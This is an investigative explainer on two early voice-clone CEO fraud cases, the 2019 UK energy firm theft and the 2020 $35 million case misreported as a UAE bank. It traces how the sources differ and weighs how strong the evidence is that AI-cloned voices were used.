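# Two Early Voice-Clone Fraud Cases: The UK Energy Firm (2019) and the "UAE Bank" (2020)

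## What happened at the UK energy firm in March 2019?

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to an account in Hungary because a caller who sounded like his German boss told him to. In January 2020 a branch manager at a Japanese company in Hong Kong sent about $35 million after a similar call. Writers on fraud usually cite these as the first thefts committed with an AI-cloned voice.

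Both cases are forms of CEO fraud, an older crime in which someone posing as a senior executive orders an employee to send money. Insurers also call it "fake president" fraud. The thief doesn't need access to the company's bank account, because the employee has it. Allianz Trade's *CEO fraud, payment diversion, fake buyer fraud*, a guide from a large credit insurer, lists the pressures that make employees comply: the boss's authority, urgency, trust in a familiar name, and fear of holding up the business. Europol's *CEO/BUSINESS E-MAIL BETRUG (CEO-BETRUG)*, a German-language leaflet from the EU's police agency, describes how the impostor calls or writes, demands an urgent payment, gets the employee to skip the normal authorisation, and sends the details later by email or through a third person. Secrecy helps because a colleague might ask questions, and so does a plausible payee, such as a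 supplier with an overdue bill or a company the boss is supposedly about to buy.

Most of this fraud has run through email. When it uses hacked or imitated business accounts, it is called business email compromise, which often overlaps with CEO fraud. Euler Hermes, the insurer that later covered the British firm's loss, described the method in an undated warning to clients, *Detailinformationen Betrugswarnung „Fake President“*. The thieves it describes break into a company's network, read its correspondence for days, learn how the boss writes and then fake the boss's email account. They often pick someone in the accounts department of a subsidiary, who has probably never met the head of the group, and tell that person not to phone. An employee who did phone would reach the real boss or hear a stranger's voice. A convincing false voice removes part of that risk for the thieves.

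Voice cloning uses machine learning on recordings of a person to produce new speech that sounds like that person. With text-to-speech, the software turns typed text into speech in the cloned voice, so a fraudster has to prepare sentences beforehand or type replies while the victim waits. Voice conversion makes one person's live or recorded speech sound like another's, and a fraudster who can run it live can hold a conversation at near normal speed. Splicing joins pieces of genuine recordings into a new message, without a learned model of the voice.

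Thieves would probably need many hours of recorded speech to fake a voice by splicing, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), which made the British case public. The Washington Post's report, which ran in full as the Daily Herald's *An AI first*, noted that Lyrebird, a voice-cloning startup, asked its users for as little as one minute. The fake voice also did not have to be perfect. Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security company Symantec, told the Post that some faked voices would not fool a listener in calm surroundings, and that thieves explained away glitches and delays by claiming to be in an elevator, in a car or hurrying to a flight. Such voices are a kind of deepfake, the common word for audio, video or images that someone has made or altered with machine learning to show a real person saying or doing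 something they did not.

### The call and the transfer

The Journal published its report on 30 August 2019, about five months after the theft, and the Post followed on 4 September with a longer piece by Drew Harwell. Both relied on Euler Hermes, an insurer owned by the Munich-based group Allianz. The Journal's source was Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer and one of the two people who signed its "fake president" warning. The Post's sources were a spokeswoman, Antje Wolters, and an email the insurer passed on, in which the victim described what had happened.

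The victim ran the British subsidiary of a German energy company. (The Journal calls him its chief executive and the Post its managing director.) Late one Friday afternoon in March, he received a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of the German parent company; neither paper gives the date. The caller addressed him by name and asked him to wire money urgently to a supplier in Hungary. The Post reports that the caller said the payment would save the company from late-payment fines, and the Journal reports that the victim was told to make it within an hour. The bank details came by email.

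He found the request "rather strange", as he wrote afterwards, but the voice was so lifelike that he felt he had to comply. He had spoken directly with his boss several times, Wolters told the Post, and he recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, Kirsch told the Journal. He sent the €220,000, then worth about $243,000.

Much of this was typical of CEO fraud. The order went from a parent company to a subsidiary, the money went to a foreign account in a region that Euler Hermes had singled out in its warning, and the call came at the end of a working day, which Allianz Trade lists among the favourite times for such fraud. But the choice of victim was unusual. Fraudsters who work by email prefer an employee who does not know the boss and so has nothing to compare the message with. Here the thieves targeted someone who knew the boss's voice well, and this helped them.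 Neither paper mentions a demand for secrecy. A request to pay an overdue invoice is ordinary and perhaps did not need one.

The emails are the least documented part of the case. City A.M.'s *UK energy boss conned out of £200,000 in ‘deep fake’ fraud*, citing the Mail on Sunday, quotes the director's later reference to "the calls and emails" he had received, so there was probably more than one email. Nobody has published them or explained whether the thieves had broken into the boss's account or imitated it. If they had been reading the company's email, that would explain how they knew whom to call and how to address him. Either way, the theft combined telephone fraud with business email compromise, although most retellings mention only the voice.

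### The later calls

The thieves tried for a second payment and failed. On how they failed, the two papers part company. The Journal counts three calls and does not mention any conversation between the director and his real boss. In the Post that conversation is the climax of the story, while the Austrian phone number and the false promise of reimbursement, both prominent in the Journal, do not appear. City A.M. has pieces of each version, along with a fuller quotation from the director. Most of the details fit together if the false boss rang at least five times:

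1. On Friday afternoon the caller orders the payment to Hungary, and the director makes it.
2. After the transfer has gone through, the caller rings to report that the parent company has sent money to reimburse the British firm. Only the Journal has this call.
3. Later the same day, according to the Journal, the caller asks for a second payment, this time from an Austrian number. The director does not pay.
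4. The director rings his real boss, whom the sources call "Johannes", from his office phone. While they are talking, his mobile rings with a call from "Johannes", and he ignores it.
5. Less than a minute after that conversation ends, the false Johannes rings again. The director asks who is calling and the line goes dead. This comes from the director's words in City A.M.

The fourth step has the best support because the director described it in writing, in the email that the Post quoted. He said the false Johannes "was demanding to speak to me" while the director still had the real Johannes on the line. The two quotations differ slightly on whether the false Johannes was "demanding to speak" or just ringing a mobile that nobody answered, but the director seems to have been imprecise in retelling the same story.

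One discrepancy that is harder to reconcile concerns the reimbursement. The Journal reported that the caller claimed, after the theft, that the money was already on its way, and that the director became suspicious later that day because it had not arrived. City A.M. reported that the caller promised to replace the money the following day. If the first call came late on a Friday, an ordinary bank transfer from Germany would not have arrived on the Saturday, and the director could hardly have noticed it was missing before the next week. The two versions cannot both be right. The Journal's is earlier and names its source, which is some reason to prefer it, but no published document settles the question.

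The papers also differ on what made the director suspicious. The Journal gives two reasons, the missing reimbursement and the Austrian phone number, and later emphasizes the number. (City A.M. contrasts it with a German number, which implies that the earlier calls had appeared to come from Germany.) The Post reports only that he grew suspicious after the second request for money and checked with his boss. These accounts are compatible, since the second request came from an Austrian number before any money had been reimbursed.

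A third version is harder to reconcile with the others. In *Fraud 3.0*, an opinion article published in The Brussels Times some months after the fraud, Wilfried Verstraete, then chairman of Euler Hermes, wrote that the scheme collapsed through bad luck, because the false chief executive happened to call at the same moment as the real one. Otherwise, he wrote, the fraud "might well have continued". Both newspapers report that the director was already suspicious by then and that the overlapping calls confirmed his suspicion. According to the Post, the real Johannes was on the line only because the director had called him. Verstraete also gives the sum as $220,000 instead of €220,000, so his article is a poor guide to the details.

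The voice itself did not arouse suspicion in any of these versions. The director told the Mail on Sunday that it was "identical" even in the last call, when he already knew he was talking to a thief. He caught the fraud through checks unrelated to sound, most importantly by calling his boss himself. Euler Hermes had similarly advised its clients to verify payments by phone, using a number from the company's own records rather than one in the suspect message.

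### The money and the claim

By then nobody could recover the €220,000. It had gone from the Hungarian account to Mexico and from there to other places that neither paper names, and the Post reported that it had disappeared. Euler Hermes covered the company's claim in full, and Verstraete meant this insurance payment when he wrote that the German company had got "its money back".

The company reported the theft to the police, but Kirsch told the Journal that the investigation had ended with no suspects identified. Europol took no part in it. Neither paper names the police force that handled the case or the country it was in. Without a suspect there was no trial, so there is no court file like the one for the 2020 fraud.

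Euler Hermes declined to name the two companies. They, the director and his boss have all stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask the victims what happened. "Johannes" may or may not be the boss's real first name; the insurer's staff called the case "the false Johannes" among themselves. The Journal quoted an official from Europol and another from a United Nations crime institute, but they spoke about the general danger and had no first-hand knowledge of this theft. The director's words reached the Post through the insurer. City A.M. does not explain how the Mail on Sunday obtained its longer quotation, but the quotation covers the same moment as the email and may well have come through the insurer too.

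The public story effectively has one source, an insurer that sells cover against this type of crime. Verstraete opened his article by saying his company had been "waiting for this for months", and he credited the victim's fraud policy with the happy ending. This commercial interest calls for caution, but it gives little reason to doubt that a theft took place. Euler Hermes paid the claim out of its own funds, and insurers normally examine the transfer and the correspondence before doing so. Its evidence that the voice was synthetic is weaker, since nobody recorded the call and the insurer did not know which software the thieves had used.

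Euler Hermes, which was renamed Allianz Trade in March 2022, has continued to warn clients about cloned voices but has added no facts about the 2019 case. In Allianz Trade's *New technologies make fraud even more dangerous*, one of its fraud managers says the industry fears that "deep voice" fraud will take off. A 2024 company statement, published on the Swiss trade magazine site m-q.ch as *Allianz Trade claims statistics*, reports a 31 per cent rise in fake-president cases in 2023. In it Tom Alby, a digital executive at the insurer, recalls that a few years earlier voice cloning was only for "absolute specialists" and the quality was often questionable. His account is hard to reconcile with Verstraete's claim, in his article on the 2019 theft, that anyone could get the technology over the internet for a few hundred dollars.

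German-language coverage does not fill the gaps, although the parent company was German. *Fake President Trick*, by the insurance broker exali, retells the story and adds only that the false boss blamed the hurry on the time difference between Germany and Britain. Germany is an hour ahead, so the excuse would have made some sense late on a Friday. But exali gives no source for this detail, and neither the Journal nor the Post mentions it.

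## What happened in the $35 million case of January 2020, and was the victim a UAE bank?

Unlike the British theft, the fraud of January 2020 is described in a court document. The U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner's Appointment* (2021), here called the 2020 filing, in federal court in Washington on 13 October 2021. One paragraph of the seven-page document describes the crime, and nearly every later account of the case is based on that paragraph.

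### A request for bank records

The filing is a request to a US court for the power to gather evidence for a foreign investigation, not an indictment or a court's finding. Prosecutors in Dubai were investigating a group of people for money laundering, and Emirati authorities had traced some of the money to two accounts at Centennial Bank in the United States. The Ministry of Justice of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) asked the US government for help getting the account records. Rachel Hertz, a trial attorney at the US Justice Department, then asked the court to appoint her as a "commissioner", who can subpoena such evidence. No treaty obliges the United States to assist the UAE, but Hertz wrote that it generally does so out of comity, or courtesy between states.

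She argued only that her office had authorised the request, that it came from a proper foreign authority, and that money laundering is a crime in the UAE. She didn't have to prove that the fraud had happened as Dubai described it, and the judge didn't have to decide whether it had. She also asked to proceed without notifying anyone except the recipients of her subpoenas, so the suspects had no chance to dispute the account. The draft order attached to the application is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether the judge granted the request.

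The account of the crime is therefore second-hand. Hertz was summarising what Emirati authorities had told her department, and she began the paragraph with "According to Emirati authorities". OffshoreAlert's *United Arab Emirates* (2021), an entry in an online library of court papers, is rightly cautious, describing the fraud as "suspected" and saying that a fake voice was "allegedly" used.

### The fraud, step by step

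The target was the branch manager of a firm identified in the 2020 filing only as "the Victim Company". On 15 January 2020 he took a phone call that supposedly came from company headquarters. The manager believed the call was genuine because the caller sounded like the company's director. He also received several related emails that he believed were from the director.

The false director told the manager by phone and email that the company was about to acquire another one and that a lawyer named Martin Zelner had authority to coordinate the purchase. "Zelner" then sent the manager several emails, including a letter of authorization supposedly from the director. He asked for $35 million to be sent to several accounts as part of the acquisition, and the manager transferred it. The sum was more than 140 times what the British firm had lost.

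Most of this is ordinary CEO fraud on a very large scale, with the familiar pretext of a takeover and the lawyer as the third person who supplies the details. (There is no mention in the filing of a demand for secrecy, though an employee might assume that a takeover was confidential.)

The cloned voice seems to have mattered less than in the British case, where the fake boss himself ordered the payment over the phone. In 2020 the request for money came from Zelner, after the manager had seen a series of emails and a letter, and Hertz attributed the manager's compliance to all "these communications" together. The call made the other communications believable. Robert Lemos's Dark Reading article, *Deepfake Audio Nabs $35M in Corporate Heist*, described the crime as a combination of business email compromise and deepfake audio.

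The filing does not show how many calls there were, how long they lasted, or whether the thieves had hacked the director's email account or only imitated it. It also does not show how the company discovered the fraud or whether the manager tried to call the director back. Etay Maor, a security strategist at Cato Networks, told Dark Reading that "a simple phone call to verify the request" could have prevented the loss.

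The filing mentions AI in one sentence, which states that the Emirati investigation found the defendants had used "deep voice" technology to simulate the director's voice. Hertz cited no recording or test to support this finding.

Zelner is the only person named in the story, and the name may be false. Forbes' *UAE Police*, the article by Thomas Brewster that made the case public on 14 October 2021, reports that a US-based lawyer called Martin Zelner had not replied to a request for comment. Nothing in the filing connects that lawyer with the crime. The thieves may have used a real lawyer's name so that a quick internet search would find him, or invented a name that happened to match his.

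### The money

In January 2020, the $35 million went from the company to bank accounts in several countries. The 2020 filing describes a complex scheme involving "at least 17 known and unknown defendants", none of whom it names. "Defendants" suggests that they had already been charged, but the filing elsewhere calls them "targets" of an investigation, so the word may be only a loose translation or a lawyer's habit. Some of the 17 were evidently involved to move money, since the transfers that reached the United States came from two of the defendants and not directly from the victim.

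Those two transfers, for $199,987.75 and $215,985.75, arrived at Centennial Bank on 22 January, a week after the call. Each was less than $15 short of a round figure ($200,000 and $216,000), perhaps because a bank deducted fees along the way. Together they came to $415,973.50, about 1.2 per cent of $35 million.

The American part of the case was therefore small, and it is the only part with exact public figures. There is no public breakdown of the other $34.6 million, list of the countries it went to, or statement of how much anyone recovered. The case might never have become public if Emirati investigators had not needed records from an American bank.

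### How a company became a bank

In Brewster's first version, "a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates" took the call. The caller seemed to be a company director the manager had spoken to before, and he said he needed the bank to authorise transfers for his company's acquisition. Other outlets repeated this account at once. Gizmodo, for example, reported in *Bank Robbers in the Middle East Reportedly 'Cloned' Someone's Voice* that criminals stole the money from a "United Arab Emirates bank".

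The filing does not support that version. It does not identify the victim as a bank or give the victim's location. In the filing, the caller claimed to be from the headquarters of the manager's own company, and that company was the supposed buyer. In Brewster's telling, the caller posed as an outside customer giving instructions to his bank. The difference matters because CEO fraud, in which an employee obeys someone posing as his boss, calls for different precautions than a bank's failure to check a customer's identity.

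Forbes corrected the article on 2 May 2023, more than eighteen months after publishing it. According to the note at its end, the UAE's foreign ministry had told the magazine that the affected company was an unnamed Japanese business, although Dubai investigators were leading the inquiry. Forbes now describes the manager as "a branch manager of a Japanese company in Hong Kong" and the caller as the director of his parent business.

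Forbes seems to have published an intermediate version too. 311 Institute's *Criminals cloned a directors voice to steal $35 Million*, a website's near-copy of the Forbes article, begins with "a bank manager in the Hong Kong". An older copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 147*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, quotes Forbes with the same words. The stray "the" looks like a leftover from "the United Arab Emirates". Someone at Forbes probably replaced the country first and only later noticed that the bank was wrong as well. Neither copy shows when the change was made, so the two edits may have been hours or months apart.

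| Account | Who took the call | Where | Whom the caller imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 filing, 13 October 2021 | Branch manager of "the Victim Company" | Not stated | The director of the same company |
| Forbes, 14 October 2021 | Bank manager | UAE | A director at another company |
| Dark Reading, a week after the filing | Branch manager of a company | UAE | A director of the same company |
| Forbes as quoted by 311 Institute, date of wording unknown | Bank manager | Hong Kong | A director at another company |
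| Forbes, since 2 May 2023 | Branch manager of a Japanese company | Hong Kong | The director of the parent business |

Forbes has not explained the original mistake, so any account of it is guesswork. The most likely explanation is that "branch manager" suggests a bank to most English speakers, and that the paragraph mentions many bank accounts. Forbes probably placed the victim in the UAE because the UAE had made the request. Lemos, whose article also draws on the filing, correctly called the victim a company but also placed it in the UAE. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft*, an article on a website about telecoms fraud, reproduces the crucial paragraph in full, but its summary wrongly identifies the victim as "the company's banker".

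The victim was almost certainly not a UAE bank. The UAE's government had an interest in showing that no Emirati bank had lost $35 million to a phone scam, but its prosecutors were also running the investigation and knew who the victim was. The government's correction fits the filing, unlike the version it replaced. Hamid Al Zaabi, who headed the UAE's office against money laundering, also referred to "incidents happening outside the U.A.E." in his statement to Forbes.

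The rest of the corrected version is less well supported. Hong Kong appears in the text of the article but not in the note about what the ministry said, so the ministry is only the probable source for it. No Japanese company has publicly confirmed any of this. The victim could still have been a bank, since a Japanese bank with a Hong Kong branch would also be "a Japanese business". Nothing in the filing rules that out, but nobody with knowledge of the case has suggested it.

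According to the corrected article, the UAE was investigating because the theft "affected entities within the country". Dubai's inquiry was into money laundering, which suggests that some of the money passed through accounts in the UAE or that some of the suspects lived there. Either would give Dubai a reason to investigate even if the victim was in Hong Kong.

The original error still appears in some places that reproduce the correction. The Japanese edition of the AI Incident Database's entry, *インシデント 147*, has the corrected opening under a Forbes headline that still contains the phrase "$35 Million Bank Heist". The entry's own machine-translated summary merges the two versions and describes the victim's employee as a bank branch manager at a Japanese company.

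### The search for an outcome

No public record shows that anyone has stood trial for the $35 million fraud. Several other cases resemble it closely enough to cause confusion.

The report closest in time came from Hong Kong. *HK$310 million Japanese bank swindle biggest of year so far* (Lo, 2020) described how the US branch of a Japanese bank had sent about $40 million to five Hong Kong accounts. The bank went to the Hong Kong police in January 2020. The month, city, nationality and rough size match the $35 million case, but the crime was different. The fraudsters had posed as one of the bank's customers, the money went into Hong Kong, and the police stopped about 80 per cent of it before it could leave. The article mentions no cloned voice or acquisition. Such thefts were common in Hong Kong, where the police counted 139 cases of commercial email fraud in the first two months of that year.

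Hong Kong's later deepfake statistics do not help establish what happened. In *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong Government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the security secretary listed three deepfake frauds, the earliest from August 2023. A telephone fraud from 2020 could be missing from that list because the police began counting such cases separately only in 2023, or because the reply defines deepfakes in terms of synthetic images.

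The Japanese media group Nikkei disclosed a loss of about $29 million. According to Nikkei Asia's *Nikkei's US arm hit by $29m fraudulent transfer to Hong Kong*, an employee of its American subsidiary had followed the instructions of someone posing as a Nikkei executive. The money went to Hong Kong, whereas in the corrected Forbes story Hong Kong was where the victim worked. No company appears to have announced a loss that fits the 2020 case.

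Dubai has convicted people for a fraud of this general kind. *Eight individuals and three companies convicted for cyber fraud and money laundering*, a government announcement from the Dubai Media Office, describes a gang that read a company's email and stole about 14 million dirhams (under $4 million) from its account, roughly a tenth of the sum in the 2020 case. The main defendant got three years in prison. The announcement does not mention phone calls, a false director or Japan.

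### Operation Monopoly

The closest apparent match is a police operation that Dubai Police announced on 9 November 2023, six months after Forbes corrected its story. They said they had arrested 43 people in "Operation Monopoly" and identified the gang's leader and 20 accomplices abroad. The gang was accused of using AI to steal $36 million, according to The National's *Dubai Police arrest gang accused of using AI to steal $36m* (2023).

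Some of the details closely resemble those of the January 2020 case. The victims were two East Asian companies, according to a police statement quoted in Arabian Business' *Dubai Police arrest 43 suspects of AI-supergang over $36m deep-fake cyberfraud scam*. The fraudster used deepfake technology to imitate the voices of the companies' directors, called the companies' branches and told them that the parent companies were confidentially buying businesses in Dubai. Official-looking emails supported the calls. Hong Kong's police were among the forces that helped.

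*Operation Monopoly*, Aghaddir Ali's report for the newspaper Gulf News, describes two thefts, one of about $19 million and one of close to $17 million. The case began when a lawyer for the first company filed a complaint through Dubai Police's website, and detectives were already watching when the gang robbed the second company. The $19 million went to a single account at a bank in Dubai, opened in 2018 by a man who had since left the country. The gang then moved the money between accounts, withdrew it and put it in the vaults of companies that store and transport cash. In the 2020 case, by contrast, one company lost $35 million, which went to several accounts in other countries.

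Even the use of cloned voices is uncertain. Ali described a gang that hacked a chief executive's email and used it to tell an accounts manager to transfer money, supposedly for the company's own branch in Dubai. Neither Ali nor Sahim Salim, who covered the operation for the Khaleej Times, mentioned a phone call or a cloned voice. *Dubai Police dismantle international cybercrime syndicate*, a report by the radio station Hit 96.7, includes both the hacked emails and the deepfakes. The police may have given some outlets more detail than others, or the deepfakes may have been used in only one of the two thefts.

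None of these reports gives a date for the thefts, so the timing does not rule out a connection with the January 2020 case. One gang could have committed all three frauds, or several gangs could have used the same method. But neither of the two losses is close to $35 million on its own, and the police described two victims, while the filing describes one. No published source links Operation Monopoly to the 2020 case.

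## How strong is the evidence that AI-cloned voices were used?

Nobody has published a recording of either call or a technical test of either voice. The claim that software produced the voice comes from an insurer in the 2019 theft and from UAE investigators in the 2020 fraud.

### Who said it was AI, and on what basis

Euler Hermes had no recording of the false Johannes and could not name the software. Its spokeswoman, Antje Wolters, still stated as fact to the Post that the software had imitated "the tonality, the punctuation, the German accent". She must have been relaying the director's impression of the voice.

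The rest of the case for AI came from Rüdiger Kirsch, the insurer's fraud expert. He told The Wall Street Journal that he believed the thieves had used commercial voice-generating software. He had tried one such product on his own voice, and the copy sounded real to him. His test is some evidence that a commercial tool could clone a voice convincingly in 2019, at least for a speaker willing to record himself, but it can't show that anyone had used one on Johannes. In the same article, Philipp Amann of Europol said that criminals might have used AI in earlier cases without the authorities noticing. No one quoted there raised the opposite possibility, that the insurer had mistaken a human impersonator for software.

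The only evidence for the 2020 case is one sentence about "deep voice" technology in the U.S. Department of Justice's filing, which gives no method for the finding. Nobody who repeated the finding is known to have checked it. The phrase is also ambiguous. Deep Voice was a series of speech systems from the Chinese company Baidu, and *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a cloning system built on the third of them. The investigators may have meant those systems, but more likely they meant cloned voices in general, as Allianz Trade's fraud manager did.

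Forbes wrote that the fraudsters had "allegedly" used voice-shaping tools. Dubai's prosecutors had not answered its questions when it published. A UAE official later sent the magazine a statement that referred to "imposter fraud" and did not mention cloned voices.

### Other ways to fake the boss

A human impersonator could have done both voices. Between 2015 and 2016, a gang posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked rich and powerful people to pay for supposed secret operations by the French state. On video calls, one member wore a silicone mask of Le Drian and sat behind a fake official desk. According to AFP, the gang called more than 150 people by phone and video and fooled three, who paid about $65 million in total. One of them, the Turkish businessman Inan Kirac, allegedly sent more than $47 million, thinking it was ransom for two journalists held hostage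 in Syria. DW's *France* (2020) reported that a Paris court sentenced the ringleader, Gilbert Chikli, to 11 years in prison. An appeals court later cut the term to 10.

The gang succeeded in three of 150 attempts, or 2 per cent, which was enough to make it rich. But AFP does not report how well the three victims knew the minister. The British director had spoken to his boss several times, so a mimic would have found him harder to fool.

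The fraud against the Indian arm of Tecnimont, an Italian engineering company, is a closer match, because the thieves imitated the victim's superiors. Roy (2019), in *Chinese group swindles $18.5 million from Indian arm of Italian company*, summarised a police complaint that the Economic Times had reported. The thieves emailed the head of the Indian business from an account resembling the chief executive's. They then held conference calls about a "confidential" acquisition in China, in which different gang members played the chief executive, other senior managers and a Swiss lawyer. The Indian head sent the money to Hong Kong in three payments. Roy does not mention voice software.

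The fraud against Nikkei's American subsidiary in September 2019 followed almost the same script as the January 2020 case, four months earlier. The Hong Kong Court of First Instance's *Nikkei America, Inc. And Another v Jialong Trade Ltd And Others* (2020) sets out the company's account. A vice president took a call from someone posing as the head of the Japanese parent company, who told him about a confidential acquisition and said an attorney would send payment instructions. The "attorney" emailed a power of attorney that the head of the company had supposedly signed, and then bank details. Over the next three days the caller rang again to ask for more, and the money went out to accounts belonging to five Hong Kong companies. In the judgment's account of the calls, the caller is simply "an imposter". (The judge ruled on the company's pleadings alone because the defendants had filed no defence,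 so nobody tested this account in court.)

The Nikkei caller might also have used a clone without anyone suspecting it. But the case shows that fraudsters had already used a false director, a false lawyer and a forged letter against a Japanese company, and that a victim could describe such a fraud without mentioning AI. If Dubai's investigators had also written "imposter", the January 2020 fraud would probably be as little known as the Nikkei one.

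If a machine produced the voices, the thieves could have used several methods. A few prepared sentences would cover what the papers report of the first call in 2019: the director's name, an urgent payment, a supplier in Hungary, and details to follow by email. The thieves could have played these as recorded clips, which cloning software could have made from typed text. Splicing the clips from genuine recordings looks least likely, since the thieves would have needed recordings of Johannes saying those words, or enough of his speech to build the words from smaller pieces.

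Prepared clips stop working when the victim asks something unexpected. If the caller does answer, the pause before the reply would help to distinguish typed text-to-speech from live voice conversion or a human mimic. The Journal reported that it was unclear whether the thieves had used bots to respond to the director's questions, which suggests that he asked some. Nobody has published what he asked or how quickly he got an answer. In the last conversation, the director asked who was calling, and the line went dead. A thief with only clips to play might hang up then, but so would any thief who realised that the director had recognised the fraud.

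The accent is also weak evidence of cloning, because a German-speaking fraudster would have a German accent without any software. One of the calls came from an Austrian number, which fits that explanation, although fraudsters can easily get a foreign number.

### How much "it sounded like him" proves

The director's testimony is good evidence that the voice was convincing, but much weaker evidence of what produced it. The calculation in the next paragraph shows why, using only invented numbers.

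Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the voice was cloned, a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that a victim is twice as likely to say "it sounded exactly like him" after hearing a clone as after hearing another kind of fake. That testimony raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. An investigator who started at even odds would reach 67 per cent on the same testimony, so with evidence this weak the conclusion depends mostly on the starting guess. If there were instead a recording, and a laboratory found a feature in it that is 50 times likelier in cloned speech than in the alternatives, the 1 to 9 odds would become 50 to 9, or 85 per cent.

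The testimony gets such a low factor because most victims will say that the voice sounded like the boss, whether they heard a clone or a talented mimic. Employees who hear a bad imitation hang up, and newspapers don't write about those calls, so the reported victims are the people who found the voice convincing and paid.

A factor of two may still be too low. The best evidence for a higher one comes from Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who judged whether both clips came from the same person. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83 per cent of the time. For clips of two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11 per cent.

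On those figures, a clone is about 7.5 times as likely as a similar-sounding stranger to pass for the right person. That would raise the probability of a clone to about 45 per cent from the invented starting odds of 1 to 9. But 7.5 is too high for the 2019 case. The strangers in the experiment were talking normally, while a fraudster would be trying to sound like the boss, and a gang could choose its best mimic. The clones also came from software about five years newer than anything available in March 2019.

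In other experiments, listeners judged whether a voice was human. In a second test by Barrington and colleagues, 300 people heard one clip at a time and correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used 40 real voices and 40 clones, each made from about four minutes of speech. Their 50 listeners called the clones human 58 per cent of the time and the real voices 62 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers repeated the test with 50 new listeners and added some voices that were more obviously artificial, the figures rose to 70 and 72 per cent respectively. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reported that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did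 not make them better at identifying those voices.

Barrington and colleagues cite three studies, published between 2022 and 2024, in which listeners did better against older clones, telling them from real voices with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. Clones made with early 2019 software would presumably have been easier still to detect in a quiet room. But the director was on the phone and under pressure, and he had no reason to listen for a fake. He also had an advantage over the listeners in these experiments, who were judging strangers' voices. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from their clips, and none of the listeners in either study could talk back to the voice. The experiments therefore can't show whether a clone from 2019 would have fooled him, but they do show that a listener's confidence is a poor guide to whether a voice is real or cloned.

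### What cloning software could do at the time

Laboratory researchers could clone a voice from short samples a year before the British theft. Arık and colleagues trained a model on 820 hours of speech from almost 2,500 people so that it learned how voices differ, then gave it a few short clips of someone new. One method retrained the whole model on the new speaker, which took at most five minutes. Another converted the voice into a set of numbers in less than four seconds. Both could then generate speech from text in about half a second, and more clips gave a closer likeness. Researchers at Google published a comparable system later in 2018.

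The public had access to simpler tools, including Lyrebird's, which needed only a minute of speech. The quality of such quick copies is disputed. Alexander Adam, a data scientist at the AI company Faculty, said in the BBC's *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'* that a realistic fake typically took hours of good recordings and thousands of pounds' worth of computing. Two years later, Alsever (2021) said in *Beware* that 45 minutes of audio were needed. A minute may have been enough for a recognisable copy, and an hour or more for a convincing one. The thieves would also have needed recordings of Johannes, preferably in English, and nobody has said where they might have found them.

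A cloned voice can pass more easily over the phone, because an ordinary phone line carries only a narrow band of frequencies and removes some of the detail that would reveal the clone's flaws. The same loss of detail also helps a human mimic, so a convincing voice on a bad line is even weaker evidence of cloning than one on a good line.

Delay was the bigger obstacle. Even if software could speak a sentence in half a second, the thief had to type it first, and several seconds of silence before each reply would soon sound odd. The kind of excuse Shintre described might explain one or two such gaps. Live voice conversion would have removed the problem, but it seems not to have been available. According to Arık and colleagues, neural-network conversion systems typically needed many paired recordings of the two speakers to learn from, and a fraudster would be unlikely to have these for his victim's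 boss. In May 2021 Alsever reported that most voice cloning still relied on typed text. Respeecher, a startup that sold the newer speech-to-speech kind, was still only planning a real-time tool.

If the 2019 thieves used a cloned voice, the call was therefore most likely short and made up of prepared sentences, perhaps with a few typed replies. The same applies to the January 2020 call, since emails from the false director and lawyer could have supplied most of the detail. If either caller talked freely for several minutes, a human impersonator is much more likely. The two victims could probably have said whether this happened, but no published account describes the conversations.

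### A voicemail that somebody kept

In June 2020 an employee of a technology company got a voicemail from someone claiming to be its chief executive, who wanted help with "an urgent business deal". The employee was suspicious and passed it to the legal department. The company brought in Nisos, a security consultancy, which published its analysis as *The Rise of Synthetic Audio Deepfakes* (2020). Nisos had a recording to analyse, whereas none was available in the two famous cases.

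Nisos plotted the message as a spectrogram, a chart of the frequencies in a sound over time, and compared it with a similar recording of an ordinary human voice. The suspect message had repeated spikes in its high frequencies, and the speech was choppy. It sounded more like a standard text-to-speech system when played at 1.2 times its speed. When the analysts turned up the volume, they found no background noise, while the human recording had faint traces. They could not identify the software, and thought they would need tens or even hundreds of other files from the same attacker to do so.

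Nisos concluded that the message was synthetic, and it probably was, but the firm's method was fairly rough. It published one comparison recording and no error rate, and noise-reduction software can also leave a recording silent between words. One of its researchers told Vice's *Listen to This Deepfake Audio Impersonating a CEO in Brazen Fraud Attempt* that the fakers seemed to have chopped up every word and pasted them back together. That sounds more like splicing than a learned model of a voice. Even with a recording, then, a spectrogram was not enough to tell these explanations apart. Another researcher thought the voice sounded human but not enough like the chief executive. If this was typical of what criminals could make in mid-2020, a clone made a year earlier that could fool someone who knew the speaker would have been exceptional.

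Nisos also wrote that deepfake technology was "not sophisticated enough to mimic an entire phone call". Its researchers had asked in a few online channels about deepfakes, and people there doubted that such an attack would be possible soon. Yet the same article describes the British theft, which took place over the phone, as the most famous criminal use of synthetic audio. The two statements are compatible only if the thieves' calls were very short or largely scripted.

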